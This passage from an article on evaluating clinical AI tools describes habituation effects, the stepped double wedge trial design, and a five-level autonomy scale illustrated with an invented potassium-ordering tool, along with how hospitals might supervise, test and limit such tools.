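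A negative immediate effect with positive habituation suggests that clinicians need time to learn the tool, so they should practise on simulated patients first. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, as in the example, clinicians may be relying on the tool too much or increasingly ignoring it. Wang and Baiocchi note that the signs of the effects can't distinguish these two explanations, and they recommend interviews. Inserting deliberate errors into the tool's advice would also help, because over-reliance lowers accuracy when the advice is wrong, while growing neglect lowers it when the advice is right.

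A tool's benefit can also shrink for reasons other than habituation. Suppose the tool raised accuracy by 15 points in the first month, when nobody had used it before. The immediate effect, measured in new users, is now 12 points, and the global effect is 6. Habituation accounts for six of the nine points lost. The other three reflect the fall in the immediate effect, perhaps because the patients have changed or clinicians' unaided accuracy has improved. Retraining the users would not recover those three points.

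Measuring how the tool affects clinicians' skills requires a comparison group of clinicians who work during the same period but have never had the tool. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such group.

### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design called the stepped double wedge to estimate all four effects. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, such as the one in Saudi Arabia, groups start using the tool at different times. The double version adds groups that begin with the tool and lose it at different times, plus one group that always has it and one that never does. A trial with four periods has eight groups.

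| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | On | On | On | On |
| Never | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Start in 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| Start in 3 | Off | Off | On | On |
| Start in 4 | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Stop in 2 | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Stop in 3 | On | On | Off | Off |
| Stop in 4 | On | On | On | Off |

In period 3, "Start in 3" provides F, the result for first-time users, and "Stop in 3" provides W, the result for clinicians who have just lost the tool. "Never" and "Start in 4" provide N, since neither group has used the tool yet. "Always" and "Stop in 4" provide A. The remaining two groups don't contribute to any of the four effects in that period.

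The design needs more clinicians than a simple comparison because the global effect is estimated from only six of the eight groups in period 2, four in period 3 and two in period 4. Wang and Baiocchi derive the group sizes that minimize the worst possible estimation error. With 80 clinicians and four periods, their formulas assign about 14 to "Never", 12 to "Always", 31 across the groups that start later and 22 across those that stop. A small hospital that wants only the global effect should randomly assign clinicians to have the tool throughout or not at all.

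In many trials, each clinician instead has the tool switched on for some patients and off for others. This design is convenient, but the tool can then affect patients in both groups, as may have happened in the Vimercate trial. Suppose using the tool for half the patients produces half the change in the example. Accuracy with the tool would be 79%, midway between F and A, and accuracy without it would be 68%, midway between N and W. The trial would show a benefit of 11 points, although giving clinicians the tool for every patient would improve accuracy by only six points.

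The double wedge also has practical problems. It assumes that clinicians are not influenced by whether their colleagues have the tool, which is doubtful on a ward where people ask each other for advice. It also assumes that the tool stays the same and recommends one decision at a time. Wang and Baiocchi say that many LLMs fall outside this scope, though the four effects still make sense for them. If a supplier updates its chatbot in period 3, nobody can tell whether a change in results comes from the users or the update. Some clinicians will also object to losing a tool they like, which could lower their performance even if they have lost no skill.

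### When software prepares or carries out orders

All of these tests assume that the tool gives advice and a clinician acts. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for software that does more than advise. The table applies the scale to an invented tool for hospital patients with low blood potassium.

| Level | What the potassium tool does |
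|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Shows the latest results |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends a dose of potassium |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Fills in the order, which a doctor must approve |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Orders potassium itself, within set limits |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages potassium over several days and adapts its plan |

The level applies to a particular task in a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. The potassium tool might order repeat blood tests (A3) but only recommend doses (A1).

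Moving from A1 to A2 changes the doctor's task from writing a dose to approving one. Liu and Liu require this approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A click is explicit but may not be informed. A seeded-error test at A2 should therefore show the same wrong doses to one group of doctors as advice and to another as orders ready to sign, then compare how many each group lets through. Testers could also hide the order immediately after some approvals and ask the doctor what the dose was and why the patient needed it.

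At A3, nobody approves each order in advance, so the tool's error rate matters much more. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and doctors at A1 accept two of those ten. If the tool carries out the orders itself, all ten errors reach patients. To let through no more errors than A1, the tool could make only two per 1,000. Supporting a claim that it meets this rate would take about 1,500 independent orders without an error. At A3, doctors also can no longer reject correct recommendations, an advantage this comparison leaves out.

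A silent trial can supply many of those orders, since the question is now mainly about the software. But it can't show what happens once the tool acts, because each dose changes the next potassium result and the tool then has to respond to the effects of its own earlier decisions. At A4, this continues for days while the plan changes, so evaluators have to follow whole courses of treatment, not just single orders.

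Staff can still supervise an A3 tool by reviewing some of its actions afterwards, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls human-on-the-loop. A test of this approach has to measure how long staff take to notice a deliberately planted error and whether they can still reverse it. Potassium given too fast into a vein can stop the heart within minutes, so a review the next morning would protect only later patients. For such orders, a hospital needs limits that the software can't exceed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also calls for stronger controls before the action when software can carry out its own decisions.

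Liu and Liu propose that each hospital keep an "autonomy safety case", a document that ties what the tool is allowed to do to evidence from the place where it is used and to the remaining risks. If that evidence no longer holds, the hospital would lower the tool's autonomy level or suspend it. They regard greater autonomy as optional and think some tools should stay at A1 or A2. The autonomy scale still needs testing, including whether two people would assign the same tool the same level.
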